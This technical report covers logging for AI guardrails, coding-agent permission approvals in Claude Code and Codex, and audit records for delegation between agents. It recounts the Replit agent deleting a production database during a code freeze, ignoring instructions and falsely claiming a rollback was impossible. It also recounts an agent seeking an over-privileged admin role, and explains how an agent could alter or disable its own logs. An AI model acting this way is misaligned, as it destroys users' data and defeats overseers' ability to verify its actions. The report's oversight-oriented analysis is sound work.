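| Contextual grounding | type | grounding (do the sources support the answer?) or relevance (does it address the question?) |
| Contextual grounding | score and threshold | 0 to 1 |
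| Both | action | `BLOCKED` or `NONE` |
| Both | detected | true or false |

The confidence level in AWS's *GuardrailContentFilter* is hard to interpret without the filter strength. At high strength Bedrock blocks even low-confidence matches, and at low strength it blocks only high-confidence ones. A message rated "violence, medium" would therefore pass in an application set to low strength but be blocked in one set to high.

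The assessment also includes the check's latency in milliseconds and its coverage, which is the number of characters examined out of the total. Coverage can be partial because an application can tag part of a prompt and have the guardrail examine only that part. If the guardrail examined 1,200 of 9,000 characters and found nothing, the other 7,800 could still contain content it would have flagged.

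### One answer, two thresholds

Suppose a customer asks the retailer's agent about returning a coat bought in a sale. The model answers that customers have 30 days to return sale items, but the policy it retrieved gives 30 days only for full-price items. The grounding check scores the answer 0.70 for how well the source supports it, and Bedrock blocks it because the threshold is 0.75. A week later, after complaints about too many refusals, the retailer lowers the threshold to 0.65. Bedrock then lets the same wrong answer through to the next customer, who relies on it and returns a sale coat on day 29.

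| | 2 June | 10 June |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail version | 4 | 5 |
| Score | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Threshold | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Detected | true | false |
| Action | `BLOCKED` | `NONE` |
| Customer saw | standard refusal | the wrong answer |

An investigator who had only the last two rows might conclude that the filter had failed on 10 June. The score shows that the detector gave the answer the same score as before, and the threshold explains why the result changed. The investigator can then use the guardrail version to look up in the change log who lowered the threshold, why, and whether other settings changed on the same day. This works only if the application uses numbered versions. If it calls the guardrail's working draft instead, the version is always logged as `DRAFT`, even after the settings change.

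An AWS update to the detector could also change the result. If the same answer then scored 0.78, it would pass at the old threshold, even though the retailer had changed nothing. AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter* has no field for the version of the software that computes the score. The retailer could notice such a change by scoring the same few hundred answers every week and comparing the results.

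### Estimating what the guardrail missed

Many applications log a guardrail event only when the guardrail blocks something. Suppose the retailer's grounding check examines 100,000 answers a month and blocks 2,000, and reviewers find that 1,600 of the blocked answers lacked support. Then 80% of the blocks were correct, but the number of unsupported answers the check let through is still unknown, because those are among the other 98,000, which have no logged event.

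To estimate that number, reviewers need a random sample of the allowed answers. If they read 500 and find 5 without support, the rate is 1%, or about 980 answers a month. The check would then be catching 1,600 of roughly 2,580 bad answers, or 62%. Because five is a small count, the number of misses could plausibly be anywhere from 300 to 2,300, and the share caught from about 41% to 83%. Reviewers can narrow these ranges by reading more of the answers that scored just above the threshold, where misses are likely to be most common, and then correcting for the oversampling. They can pick out those answers only if the log has a score for every "allow".

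Logged scores would also have helped the retailer before it lowered its threshold. It could have counted the blocked answers that scored between 0.65 and 0.75 and read a few dozen of them to see what the change would let through.

At 500 bytes each, records of 100,000 decisions take up 50 MB and cost less than three cents to ingest at the prices given earlier, but the application may have to save them itself. In AWS's *Troubleshooting and monitoring Amazon Bedrock Guardrails usage with Amazon CloudWatch*, the application writes guardrail results to CloudWatch, where staff can search them by category, such as financial advice. If the code writes results only after a block, the log will omit the 98,000 unblocked decisions needed for the estimate.

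### Finding, verdict, action and what the user saw

A field such as "flagged: yes" can refer to four different facts. The detector found something, the company's rule called for a block, the application withheld the text, or the user saw a refusal. Often all four are true together, which is probably why so many schemas merge them. They come apart in cases like these:

| Case | Detector's finding | Rule's verdict | What the application did | What the user saw |
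|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary block | score 0.70 | block | replaced the answer | a refusal |
| Detect-only mode | score 0.70 | report only | sent the answer | the full answer |
| Masking | a phone number | alter | replaced the number with a label | the answer without the number |
| Timeout, answer released | none | none | sent the answer unchecked | the full answer |
| Timeout, answer withheld | none | none | returned an error | an error message |
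| Late block of a streamed answer | violence, high | block | stopped partway | the first half |

AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* includes a **detect-only mode**, in which the guardrail reports a finding but leaves the text unchanged. Companies can use it to test a new policy on real traffic. Bedrock's trace records detection and action separately, so `detected` can be true while `action` is `NONE`. Anyone who counts every detection as a block will wrongly include messages that went through. The moderation flags in the Raine case raise the same problem.

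**A check that times out** produces no finding, so the application has to decide whether to release the text without one. Kubernetes' *Observability in Agentic Networking*, a proposal for recording the traffic between agents and tools, has one field for the action taken (`allow` or `deny`) and another for the outcome of the check (`success`, `failure` or `unknown`). A message that passed the check would be logged as `allow` and `success`, and one released after a timeout as `allow` and `failure`. If the log recorded only the action, readers couldn't tell the two apart.

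The names are easy to misread, though. In one of the proposal's sample traces, a gateway blocks an agent from deleting a customer's data. The span for the permission check has the outcome "success" because the check worked, while the audit span beside it has "failure" because the gateway denied the request. The agent's own span for the tool call has the status "OK". A reader who opened only the agent's span would think the deletion had gone ahead.

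Microsoft publishes an OpenTelemetry library with separate functions for recording a guardrail's findings and its decision. The sample code sets the decision to "allow" when the span starts and changes it to "deny" after the check. If the check crashed, the span could still show "allow" even though the check had not finished. Starting with "unknown" would be safer.

Masking produces two versions of a text, the original and the masked one. The log should record which version it holds and whether the guardrail masked the text before or after the model read it. If the guardrail masked an order number in the input, the model never received the number, so failing to look it up was not the model's error.

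**Streaming** means showing an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. Bedrock can check a stream synchronously, holding back each piece until its check is done, or asynchronously, showing pieces before their checks finish. With asynchronous checks, the user may read several sentences before Bedrock blocks the answer, so what they saw would match neither the model's complete output nor the refusal message.

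According to NVIDIA's *Capturing Prompt and Response Content*, the company's open-source NeMo Guardrails library deals with this directly by recording the model's raw response on one span and the text the application returned to the caller on another. The two spans use different field names to avoid confusion. When a response is streamed, the caller's span contains exactly the pieces delivered, even if the connection breaks halfway. If it does break, the model's span contains none of the response, because the library doesn't save partial model output.

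By default, the same library records the guardrails' decisions but no text, so it also leaves out the written reason for a block. Two functions run the library's checks without calling the main model. `check_async()` produces spans, but `check()` runs with tracing off and records nothing.

### The proposals to OpenTelemetry

Developers proposed a guardrail span named `apply_guardrail` to OpenTelemetry in December 2025. OpenTelemetry's April 2026 list of conventions had pages for events, metrics, model calls and agents, but none for guardrails. The new repository had no official release when Wang wrote in August, so the span was not in a released version by then either. NVIDIA says its guardrail fields keep their own format because there is no convention for them.

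In Microsoft's library, for example, such a span sits under the operation it protects, and an operation with several guardrails in a row gets several spans. The library's list of fields requires only the decision and the type of thing checked. The guardrail version and policy version are optional. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding* requires a category and a severity for each finding and allows a score, but it has no field for the threshold. In the coat example, an investigator could see the 0.70 but would need the policy version, and a change log that still covers it, to learn that the threshold had changed.

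Another proposal concerns actions that an application considered and deliberately didn't take. It began as a small event attached to an existing model-call span and later became a set of optional fields on OpenTelemetry's event for evaluation results. Its examples include a safety check before an action and a cost limit that passes the decision to a person. The fields would record that the application considered several outcomes and which one it chose, but not the policy's logic, the scores or the reasons. By August, this proposal hadn't appeared in a release either.

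When a guardrail has stopped an action, a good guardrail record already gives the same information in more detail. The event would add most where no guardrail was involved, for example when a workflow's own code compares three suppliers and orders from none of them. Without the event, the log would show nothing for that decision, just as if the workflow had crashed. But the event can cover only choices that pass through the application's code. Options that a model weighed in its reasoning would be missing unless the application asked the model to list them, and that list might be inaccurate.

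### The objection to keeping blocked text

Guardrails block threats, confessions, card numbers and descriptions of abuse. A log of everything they blocked therefore contains the most sensitive messages the application receives, sorted by category, which makes it useful to a thief. Masking doesn't necessarily keep personal details out of the log. Prowler, a maker of cloud-security software, warns that when Bedrock's guardrails block a message or mask personal details, such as by replacing a card number with a label, the invocation log still contains the original input and response in plain text.

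One option is to record what the detector found without recording the words themselves. In another of the Kubernetes proposal's sample traces, an agent tries to email someone a social security number and a card number. The span for the rule lists both types of data, a confidence level and where the data appeared, in this case the body of the email. These details explain why the email was blocked, but someone reading the log can't use them to check whether the detector was right.

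Kubernetes suggests referring to prompts by a fingerprint of their text when an agent retries with different wording, so that the log can show the change without storing either version. But fingerprints give short values very little protection. A British mobile number has nine digits after the opening 07, and an ordinary computer can fingerprint all billion possibilities within minutes and look for the match. Mixing an extra value into each fingerprint, as Yu and colleagues recommend for shared stores, prevents this as long as the extra value stays secret.

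Neither method is enough to judge whether the guardrail blocked a message wrongly, because a reviewer has to read the message to do that. If the company keeps the text for this purpose, it should go in a restricted store with a short retention period. According to AWS, Bedrock's logs stay in place until the company deletes the logging configuration, so the company has to set a shorter period itself.

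How long to keep blocked text depends on the category. An answer blocked because a returns policy didn't support it well enough is rarely sensitive, and the retailer could keep it as long as its other refund conversations. For blocked card numbers, a record of the type and location is usually enough, and the company can delete the text within days. Messages about self-harm or violence are harder to set a period for, since they are the most private and also the most likely to matter in court. For these, the company could keep the finding, the verdict and the action for the full period and, like a chatbot operator, keep the text longer only after a human review.

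## Coding agents and the recording of human approvals

A coding agent edits files and runs commands, often on a developer's computer and under the developer's account. Before a risky step, it may show a permission prompt, which lets the developer allow or refuse the action. The developer who answers is usually the one who requested the work, and may answer dozens of these prompts a day.

An ordinary system log shows that a command ran under the developer's account, but not whether the developer or the agent issued it. When OpenAI uses its agent Codex internally, it therefore keeps the telemetry (data about its operation) that the agent sends out.

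### What Claude Code and Codex log

Claude Code and Codex can both send events through OpenTelemetry to a server the company chooses, but this export is off by default. The table compares the events Anthropic documented in October 2026 with those OpenAI listed in *Advanced Configuration* in June.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | `claude_code.user_prompt`: length; text hidden | `codex.user_prompt`: length; text hidden |
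| Model request | `claude_code.api_request`: model, effort level, tokens, cost, duration | `codex.api_request`: attempt, status, duration; `codex.sse_event`: tokens |
| Tool decision | `claude_code.tool_decision`: tool, call identifier, accept or reject, source; command hidden | `codex.tool_decision`: approved or denied, source |
| Tool result | `claude_code.tool_result`: success, duration, sizes; command hidden | `codex.tool_result`: success, duration, part of the output |

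Codex also logs a `codex.conversation_starts` event, which records the model, the reasoning settings and the approval policy in force. Claude Code includes the effort level in every request event, so its logs would show a change like the one Anthropic made to the default effort level in March 2026.

Claude Code and Codex both hide the text of the developer's request unless the company chooses to log it. Claude Code also hides a command and its arguments until the company sets `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS=1`, whereas Codex's result event contains the tool's arguments and some of its output once export is on. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* tells companies to treat the arguments and output as sensitive. Codex's default is more useful to an investigator, but Claude Code's is safer for a company that hasn't yet decided who may read the log.

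### Where a decision came from

Each Claude Code decision has a `source` field with one of six values:

| Value | What happened |
|---|---|
| `user_temporary` | the developer chose "Yes" for this call, or allowed file edits or reads for the rest of the session |
| `user_permanent` | the developer chose "Yes, and don't ask again", which saved a rule |
| `user_reject` | the developer chose "No" |
| `user_abort` | the developer dismissed the prompt without answering |
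| `hook` | a hook, a small program that runs at set points in the agent's work, returned the decision |
| `config` | a rule, a permission mode, a command-line option or an earlier grant decided, or the tool counts as safe |

If a developer chooses "don't ask again" for a command that the agent runs 100 times, the log shows one `user_permanent` entry and 99 `config` entries. The `config` entries don't identify the rule that matched, so an investigator can't trace them to the developer's choice or distinguish them from calls that company policy allowed. In sessions without an interactive screen, the same rule produces `user_permanent` every time, as if the developer had decided 100 times. Recording the rule's identifier, creator and creation time would remove the confusion.

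Claude Code also reports `config` when the permission prompt itself fails. Before version 2.1.216 it logged these failures as `user_reject`, so a `user_reject` entry in an older log doesn't always mean that a developer refused the command.

Codex separates `user` from `config` and marks approvals that last for a whole session. Its count of approval results also includes `approved_with_amendment`, which OpenAI lists without a definition. The value could mean that the developer changed either the command or the rules for later commands.

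Both products can also replace the developer with an automatic reviewer. A March 2026 change to Codex's code gave its reviewer's decisions their own source value, `automated_reviewer`. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier model checks each tool call and sorts it as safe or risky. Claude Code's list of sources has no value for the classifier. Its decisions appear to fall under `config`, which covers the active permission mode. A separate value would be useful because a classifier can misjudge a command in ways that a fixed rule cannot. The event `claude_code.permission_mode_changed` does show when a session entered or left auto mode.

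An investigator examining an automatic decision would also need to know which model the reviewer used, which version of the policy it applied and what it read. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex's reviewer sees a compact transcript, so it may lack information the developer would have had.

### The parts of an approval record

Suppose a developer named Ana Ruiz asks an agent to delete old test accounts from a staging database, a copy of an online shop's data for testing. The agent proposes a command, and Ana approves it. A full record of the approval would have these parts:

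| Part | Example | Nearest field in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | call c7: `./purge.sh --db staging`, in the folder `/srv/shop` | `tool_parameters`, hidden by default |
| Text on the screen | "Delete old test accounts?", with the command below | none |
| Identity | Ana's account | `user.email`, if Ana signed in with a Claude account |
| Authority | may change staging data but not production data | none |
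| Time shown and time decided | 10:15:03 and 10:15:09 | start and end of the `claude_code.tool.blocked_on_user` span |
| Scope and expiry | this call only, within five minutes | `source`, in part |
| Fingerprint of the action | `a41f…` | none |

The text on the screen matters because an approval screen might show only a summary or cut off a long command. If the log contains the full command but not what the screen displayed, a reader will assume Ana saw all of it.

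The log may also not show who the user was. When developers connect with an API key or through Amazon Bedrock, it identifies only the installation and the session unless the company adds names. When staff use Claude Tag to call Claude from a shared channel, the agent works under one identity for the whole organization, and Anthropic advises against using the user fields to find out who made the request.

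The authority field records whether Ana was authorized to permit the action, which is separate from who clicked "Yes". One lookup at the time of the decision is enough to establish this here, but it takes more when agents pass authority to one another.

The waiting span in the table records how long Claude Code waited for the permission decision. It is part of Claude Code's tracing feature, which is in beta and must be turned on separately, so a company that exports only events won't have it.

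### A command that changes after approval

Ana's company runs its own approval software, which fills in connection settings after an approval. A configuration mistake makes it replace `staging` with `production`.

| Time | Event | Command | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:15:02 | Agent proposes call c7 | `./purge.sh --db staging` | `a41f…` |
| 10:15:03 | Prompt appears | `./purge.sh --db staging` | `a41f…` |
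| 10:15:09 | Ana approves c7 | `./purge.sh --db staging` | `a41f…` |
| 10:15:10 | Tool runs c7 | `./purge.sh --db production` | `7be2…` |

All four entries belong to call c7, so a log with only the call identifier would suggest that Ana approved deleting production data. The fingerprints show that she approved something else. Software that compares the fingerprints before running the command can also block it.

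In Claude Code, a permission decision can change the tool's input through a value named `updatedInput`. Anthropic notes that the decision event and the result event may then contain different parameters. With the default settings, an investigator would see neither set of parameters.

The command can also stay the same while its effect changes. If someone edits `purge.sh` at 10:15:06, while the prompt is on Ana's screen, the command she approved still matches the one that ran, and so do the fingerprints. To catch this, the fingerprint has to cover the command, the script's contents, the working folder and the database address.

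Even this has limits, since a script can download more code when it runs. When tracing is on, Claude Code passes the trace identifier to the shell commands it starts, so a script that supports OpenTelemetry can add its own spans. An ordinary cleanup script wouldn't add any, so the log would show one approved command no matter how many deletions the script made.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was testing the coding agent of Replit, an online programming service, in what NDTV described as a 12-day experiment. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted his company's database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. Two days later Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent in development had deleted data from the production database.

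Masad called this unacceptable and promised Lemkin a refund and a review of the causes. According to Fortune (2025), Replit also began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its rollback system, and was developing a mode in which the agent can only plan.

Much of the public account comes from the agent's own answers to Lemkin. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent as writing that it had violated explicit instructions and "panicked instead of thinking". SFist (2025) reported that the agent also admitted ignoring a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent wrote these explanations after the event, and a model can produce a plausible confession that doesn't match the cause.

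At least one of the agent's statements was wrong. It told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the database, but Lemkin then posted that the rollback had worked, according to LatestLY. Fortune describes the recovery as manual.

These fields would settle the main questions:

| Question | Fields | What they could show |
|---|---|---|
| What did Lemkin instruct? | text and time of each instruction; full input of the model call that proposed the deletion | whether the freeze was still in the model's input |
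| What did anyone approve? | decision, source, rule and call identifier | whether a person, a standing permission or no check at all let the deletion through |
| What ran? | exact command; database address; account used; rows before and after | whether the command named the production database or reached it through a shared setting |
| Could Replit restore the data? | backup identifiers; each restore attempt and its result | whether the agent tested the rollback before declaring it impossible |

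The first question is the most likely to remain unanswered without a full record. The application may have removed a freeze instruction from an earlier day from the model's input when it shortened the conversation, which would be a fault in the software around the model. If the instruction was still in the input, the model proposed the deletion despite it.

Restoring the data could also have destroyed some of this evidence. The Stack quotes a notice that a rollback reverts database changes and "AI conversation context" along with the code. Anyone who rolls back an environment should first copy the log to a place the rollback doesn't affect.

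Claude Code's default events would do poorly on this test. They would show that a shell command ran, when it ran and where the decision came from, but not the command itself or the freeze instruction. Turning on logging of prompts and tool details would add both. The database address could still be missing if it was in a settings file, and the number of deleted rows would be missing because the result event omits the tool's output. Claude Code can save output in its traces, but not when the call raises an error, so a command that deleted half a table and then failed would leave an error message but no output.

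Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a less damaging case. Someone at Anthropic asked Claude Code to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked the attempt. The article gives no log entries for the incident. Claude Code never produces a result event for a blocked call, so an investigator would look for the proposed role in the decision event, recorded with tool details turned on.

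### What a recorded "yes" proves

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work, which suggests that they give plans more thought.

Anthropic tested attention more directly with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, although nothing dangerous could run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this loss of attention as approval fatigue.

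Anthropic published the study to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers might have been more careful with their own code. But Anthropic's data from real use also favors auto mode. Among sessions that its safety software had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and the sessions came only from accounts that share data with the company.

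These rates give a rough idea of how much a recorded approval reduces the chance that a command is dangerous. If 10 of every 10,000 proposed commands are dangerous, and developers refuse 13.6% of those and 3% of the safe ones, they approve about 9,700 commands, of which between eight and nine are dangerous. The rate among approved commands is then about 8.9 in 10,000, down from 10 in 10,000 among those proposed. If developers refuse only 5% of dangerous commands, the rate found late in a session, it falls only to 9.8.

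The recorded "yes" still shows that somebody at the developer's keyboard allowed the action, which helps establish who was responsible. It is very weak evidence that the command was safe or that the person understood it.

Standing permissions weaken it further, because approving one broad rule can cover thousands of commands that nobody has seen. In June 2026, 5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had a rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell can. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI also allowed every command beginning with `python`. One person had permanently allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no sandbox and no approvals.

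Like people, Codex's automatic reviewer approves most of the actions it checks, around 99%. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, the restricted area where Codex may act without asking. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. A reviewer's approval rate doesn't show how many dangerous actions it misses, whether the reviewer is a person or a model.

Decision time is mainly informative when it is short. At four words a second, a 200-word script takes 50 seconds to read, so a developer who answered "yes" after 0.8 seconds can't have read the script in that prompt. A developer who took 50 seconds could have read it carefully or been on the phone. Anthropic's published results don't include decision times, so we can't tell from them whether the testers who answered slowly caught more. The number of prompts the developer had already answered in the session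 may be a better warning sign, and an investigator can count those from the decision events.

A company can also measure developers' attention as Anthropic did, by occasionally showing them a fake dangerous command that cannot run. Testing 50 developers once a month would produce 600 results in a year, enough to estimate the catch rate to within about three percentage points if that rate is near the testers' rate. The log must mark these prompts as tests, or an investigator may later mistake one for an attack.

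Asking developers for fewer approvals may improve oversight more than measuring the approvals they give. Developers scrutinize a plan more closely than individual commands, but a plan such as "clean up the old accounts" doesn't specify which commands the agent will run. The log would need to store the plan's text and link each later action to it, so that an investigator can see when the agent went beyond what the developer approved.

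### Logs on the developer's own machine

Shell commands often contain passwords and access keys. When tool details are on, Claude Code exports the full text of these commands, so a database password that a developer pastes into one also ends up in the company's log. The company can mask such values on the server that receives the events, but the masking rules have to cover every copy. For example, since version 2.1.287, Claude Code has written the user's prompt to two fields, `prompt` and `prompt_text`, so a rule that deletes only `prompt` leaves the text in `prompt_text`.

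A plain hash protects a short command as poorly as it protects a phone number, because someone can hash likely values and look for a match. Anthropic makes the hash of a company's Claude Code settings optional for the same reason.

The log is also a detailed record of an employee's day. Claude Code's telemetry can include the developer's email address, the times of prompts and decisions, and a count of active time that separates the person's typing from the program's work. Security staff need to connect a harmful command to an account, but a manager could use the same fields to rank developers by speed. If a company ranks developers by decision time, they will learn to wait a few seconds before clicking "Yes", and the field will lose what little value it has as evidence. Names and decision times should therefore have the same access restrictions as the text, and managers' reports can use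 totals for whole teams.

The hardest problem is that the agent may be able to change the evidence. Claude Code saves session transcripts in the developer's home folder and deletes them after 30 days by default. An agent that can run any command under the developer's account could edit them or delete them sooner. OpenAI makes the `.codex` and `.git` folders in a project read-only inside Codex's default sandbox, but turning the sandbox off removes that protection.

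Sending events to another machine as they occur protects only the events that arrive. Codex sends events in batches, the last one when it shuts down, so a crash could lose the final events, which may be the ones that explain it. If Codex runs with network access off, its telemetry can't reach the server.

A project's settings file can also turn off Claude Code's telemetry event log, though it can't set where events are sent. The file controls the log only if neither the company nor whoever starts the program has set the log option. An agent with permission to edit the file could therefore turn off the log for a later session. Companies can prevent this by setting the option in administrator-controlled settings.

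Missing events are harder to notice than altered ones. Claude Code numbers its events in order, starting from 0 each time the program starts, so a gap in the numbers shows that events were lost. But neither the numbering nor a hash chain shows whether events are missing from the end. The company can check for missing sessions by comparing its telemetry with the model provider's usage figures. If the events for one day add up to 2 million tokens and the provider counted 5 million, some of the work went unrecorded.

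## Agents that act through other agents and outside tools

Suppose the retailer stops issuing refunds itself. Its support agent now asks a payment company's agent to refund the customer £180 for one item in order 5512. The whole order cost £240. A staff member approves the £180 as before, and the payment company's agent reports success. The next day the customer sees a £240 refund in their account.

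The retailer's log shows the approval, a request to the payment company and the response "refund complete". The payment company's log shows a request from the retailer's account and a payment of £240. Neither log contains an error. The retailer's agent may have left the amount out of its request, the payment company's agent may have ignored the amount, or the payment company's refund server may only accept full refunds. Someone has to combine the two logs to find out which happened.

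### What a shared trace identifier leaves out

If the retailer sends trace context with its request, both companies' spans carry the same trace identifier, and the parent link shows that the support agent's request led to the payment. But a request can cause a payment without authorizing it. The £240 payment would have the same trace identifier and the same parent as a correct payment of £180. Any program that receives the identifier can also copy it onto its own records.

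The login details don't help much either. If all the retailer's agents use one API key, the payment company knows only that somebody with the key made the request. *Back to the Future*, a blog post by staff at NIST, the US standards agency, warns that such keys don't prove identity and that shared credentials make it hard to hold anyone accountable. Giving the support agent its own credential would identify it, but the £180 limit would still be missing.

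In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) use the term "attribution gap" for this problem, in which a call has valid credentials but nobody can trace it to a task that a person authorized. They consider such calls more dangerous than calls without credentials because they look legitimate. They cite an industry survey in which only 28% of organizations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments, but they caution that vendors' surveys can be biased.

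### A draft design for joining the records

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a way to record authority along with events. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is an individual submission, not an IETF standard. The September version expires in March 2027, and the field names in its examples are placeholders.

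According to the draft, an auditor has to link what the user wanted (intent), who passed the task to whom (delegation), what each party was allowed to do (authorization) and what happened (execution). Ordinary payment logs usually cover only execution. The draft therefore defines four types of record:

- **Interaction records** hold prompts, answers, approvals and refusals.
- **Delegation records** name the party that passes on authority, the party that receives it, the scope and any limits.
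- **Authorization transition records** hold a change in permissions, with the state before and after, the trigger and the person or agent responsible.
- **Action records** describe an operation at the point where it took effect.

The transition records matter because permissions can change while an agent is working. Suppose the staff member approves the refund at 14:06:31 and withdraws the approval at 14:06:40, and the payment runs at 14:06:45. If the log recorded only the approval, the payment would look authorized. With both transitions, an auditor can see that the permission ended before the payment ran.

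Each company writes its own records, and every request carries an "audit context" that connects them. The draft suggests HTTP headers for the trace, the preceding event, the current actor, the party it acts for, the chain of delegation and the current permissions. Existing trace context covers only the first two. The same information can instead go inside the access token, the credential that the support agent presents to the payment company. If the token is signed, this is safer, because the payment company can detect a changed limit, while a program along the way could rewrite a plain header unnoticed.

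In the draft's format, the retailer's delegation record might look like this:

```
{
  "event_id": "del-1",
  "trace_id": "t-71",
  "parent_id": "auth-1",
  "timestamp": "2026-03-05T14:06:32Z",
  "type": "delegation",
  "delegator": { "type": "agent", "id": "support-agent" },
  "delegatee": { "type": "agent", "id": "payment-agent" },
  "scope": ["refund.create"],
  "constraints": {
    "order": "5512",
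    "max_amount": "180.00 GBP",
    "expires_at": "2026-03-05T14:16:00Z"
  }
}
```

The draft's example has only an expiry time under `constraints`, so the two companies would have to agree on fields for the order and the amount.

### The joined record of the refund

With both halves in this format, the refund looks like this:

| Event | Log | User | Agent | Tool server | Scope | Parent event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
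| `int-1`: request for £180 | retailer | customer | support agent | none | none | none |
| `auth-1`: approval | retailer | staff member | support agent | none | order 5512, up to £180, until 14:16 | `int-1` |
| `del-1`: task passed on | retailer | retailer | support agent to payment agent | none | order 5512, up to £180, until 14:16 | `auth-1` |
| `act-1`: payment of £240 | payment company | retailer | payment agent | refund server | order 5512, no limit | `del-1` |
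| `int-2`: "refund complete" | retailer | retailer | payment agent to support agent | none | none | `act-1` |

The limit disappeared between `del-1` and `act-1`. Either the retailer's software never sent it or the payment company's software lost it. Both companies should record the scope as it appeared in the message and a fingerprint of that message, so that an investigator can check whether their records describe the same request. The payment agent's response also has to include the identifier `act-1` so that the retailer can record the payment as the parent of the last event.

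The "User" column changes from row to row because two parties could count as the user. The draft defines the user as the person or organization an agent acts for, and treats a human user as the original source of authority. The customer asked for this refund but has no authority over the retailer's money. Logging the payment as "on behalf of" the customer would suggest that the customer had authorized it, so the retailer needs separate fields for who asked and who gave permission.

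The same records would help in the draft's example of a user who asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be canceled. The request passes through the user's agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent, and the user can't tell which agent was responsible.

### Authority at the moment of the call

Surapani and colleagues list seven groups of fields to log for each tool call, based on a review of 89 sources. The table compares them with the Internet-Draft:

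| Field group | In the refund | In the draft's records |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | the customer's request and the task given to the agent | interaction record |
| Authorization | who delegated to whom, scope, expiry, contents of the token | audit context and token |
| Tool inputs | order number and £240, with sensitive data masked | missing from the sample action record |
| Tool outputs | payment reference | by fingerprint, if possible |
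| State of the delegation chain at the time of the call | whether the £180 permission still applied at 14:06:45 | rebuilt from delegation and transition records |
| Policy decision | rule, verdict, risk score, approval | approvals and refusals, but no field for the rule |
| Sources of the action | documents and earlier results that led to the call | the parent event |

The draft's sample action record names the service and the operation but has no field for arguments. A company that copied it exactly would log that the refund server had made a refund, but not that the refund was for £240.

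The state of the delegation chain needs its own field because a token shows only the permissions it was issued with. Withdrawing an approval nine seconds later doesn't change a token the payment agent already holds. The draft works out the current state by replaying the transitions, which saves space but gets it wrong if a transition is missing. For payments, it seems worth also copying the current state into the action record. The copy needs only a few hundred bytes, and an investigator can read it without the other company's log.

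Even a complete, signed chain does not prove that a person understood and intended the payment that followed. As Surapani and colleagues point out, a signature shows only that the holder of a key approved a request. They found no documented implementation of a workflow between two companies' agents, so they invented one and assessed it against their seven requirements for authorization. It met none of them, even partly.

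Surapani and colleagues also write that the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of NIST, has identified gaps in audit trails and in proving who did what, and that it calls for logs that agents can't tamper with. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) are more tentative in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft concept paper whose title differs from the one Surapani and colleagues cite. They ask the public how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and how to tie an agent's action to a person's authorization, but they don't answer either question.

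The first stage of the NIST project also leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, so it wouldn't help a payment company that receives requests from agents it doesn't know. On the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NCCoE still invites comments and links to a summary of those received so far.

### What existing logging systems record

Researchers' own logging systems rarely cover permissions. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026. They found 117 candidates by searching digital libraries for terms such as "agent log" and "agent provenance", concentrating on major conferences and journals. They kept studies that dealt directly with records of agents' runs, contributed substantially to producing or analyzing them, and gave enough detail to compare. They then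 searched the leading venues again and added some recent papers by hand.

They compared the logging systems on ten criteria:

- **Where the system records:** whole runs, individual model and tool calls, and exchanges between agents or components.
- **What it records:** the participants and their changing state, inputs and results, measurements such as time and cost, reasoning, and permissions.
- **How it records:** from inside the agent's software, or by intercepting traffic at a boundary.

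Most systems keep inputs, outputs and measurements, but they record reasoning, permissions and exchanges between agents less consistently. The survey compares 16 logging approaches in a table, and its text names only three of them as recording permissions and two as recording reasoning. One of the three is doubtful, because the survey describes it as keeping agents' identities and execution paths for policy checks, and identities alone don't meet the survey's own criterion for recording permissions.

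Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how easy each kind of information is to collect. Software can observe a tool's input and result directly, but it has to get the permission from somewhere else and attach it to the call. If the log omits the permission, an analyst can only infer it later. For example, the analyst might guess from the approval that the retailer's limit was £180, but that wouldn't show what the payment company was told.

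The survey excluded industry documentation and papers that only present a tool, so its findings describe research systems better than commercial products. But OpenTelemetry's conventions also have detailed fields for model and tool calls and none for approvals.

### Logging inside the agent and at its boundary

Where the software records an event also affects what an investigator can learn. Wang and colleagues found that most of the systems they reviewed record events from inside the agent's software, and few combine this with observation from outside.

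| | Inside the agent's software | At a gateway | In the operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it sees | the full prompt, the retrieved policy, the proposed call | the message that left the retailer and the answer | programs, files and network connections that the agent opened |
| What it misses | steps that nobody instrumented | the reason for the request; traffic that took another route | the purpose of an operation; work on other companies' machines |
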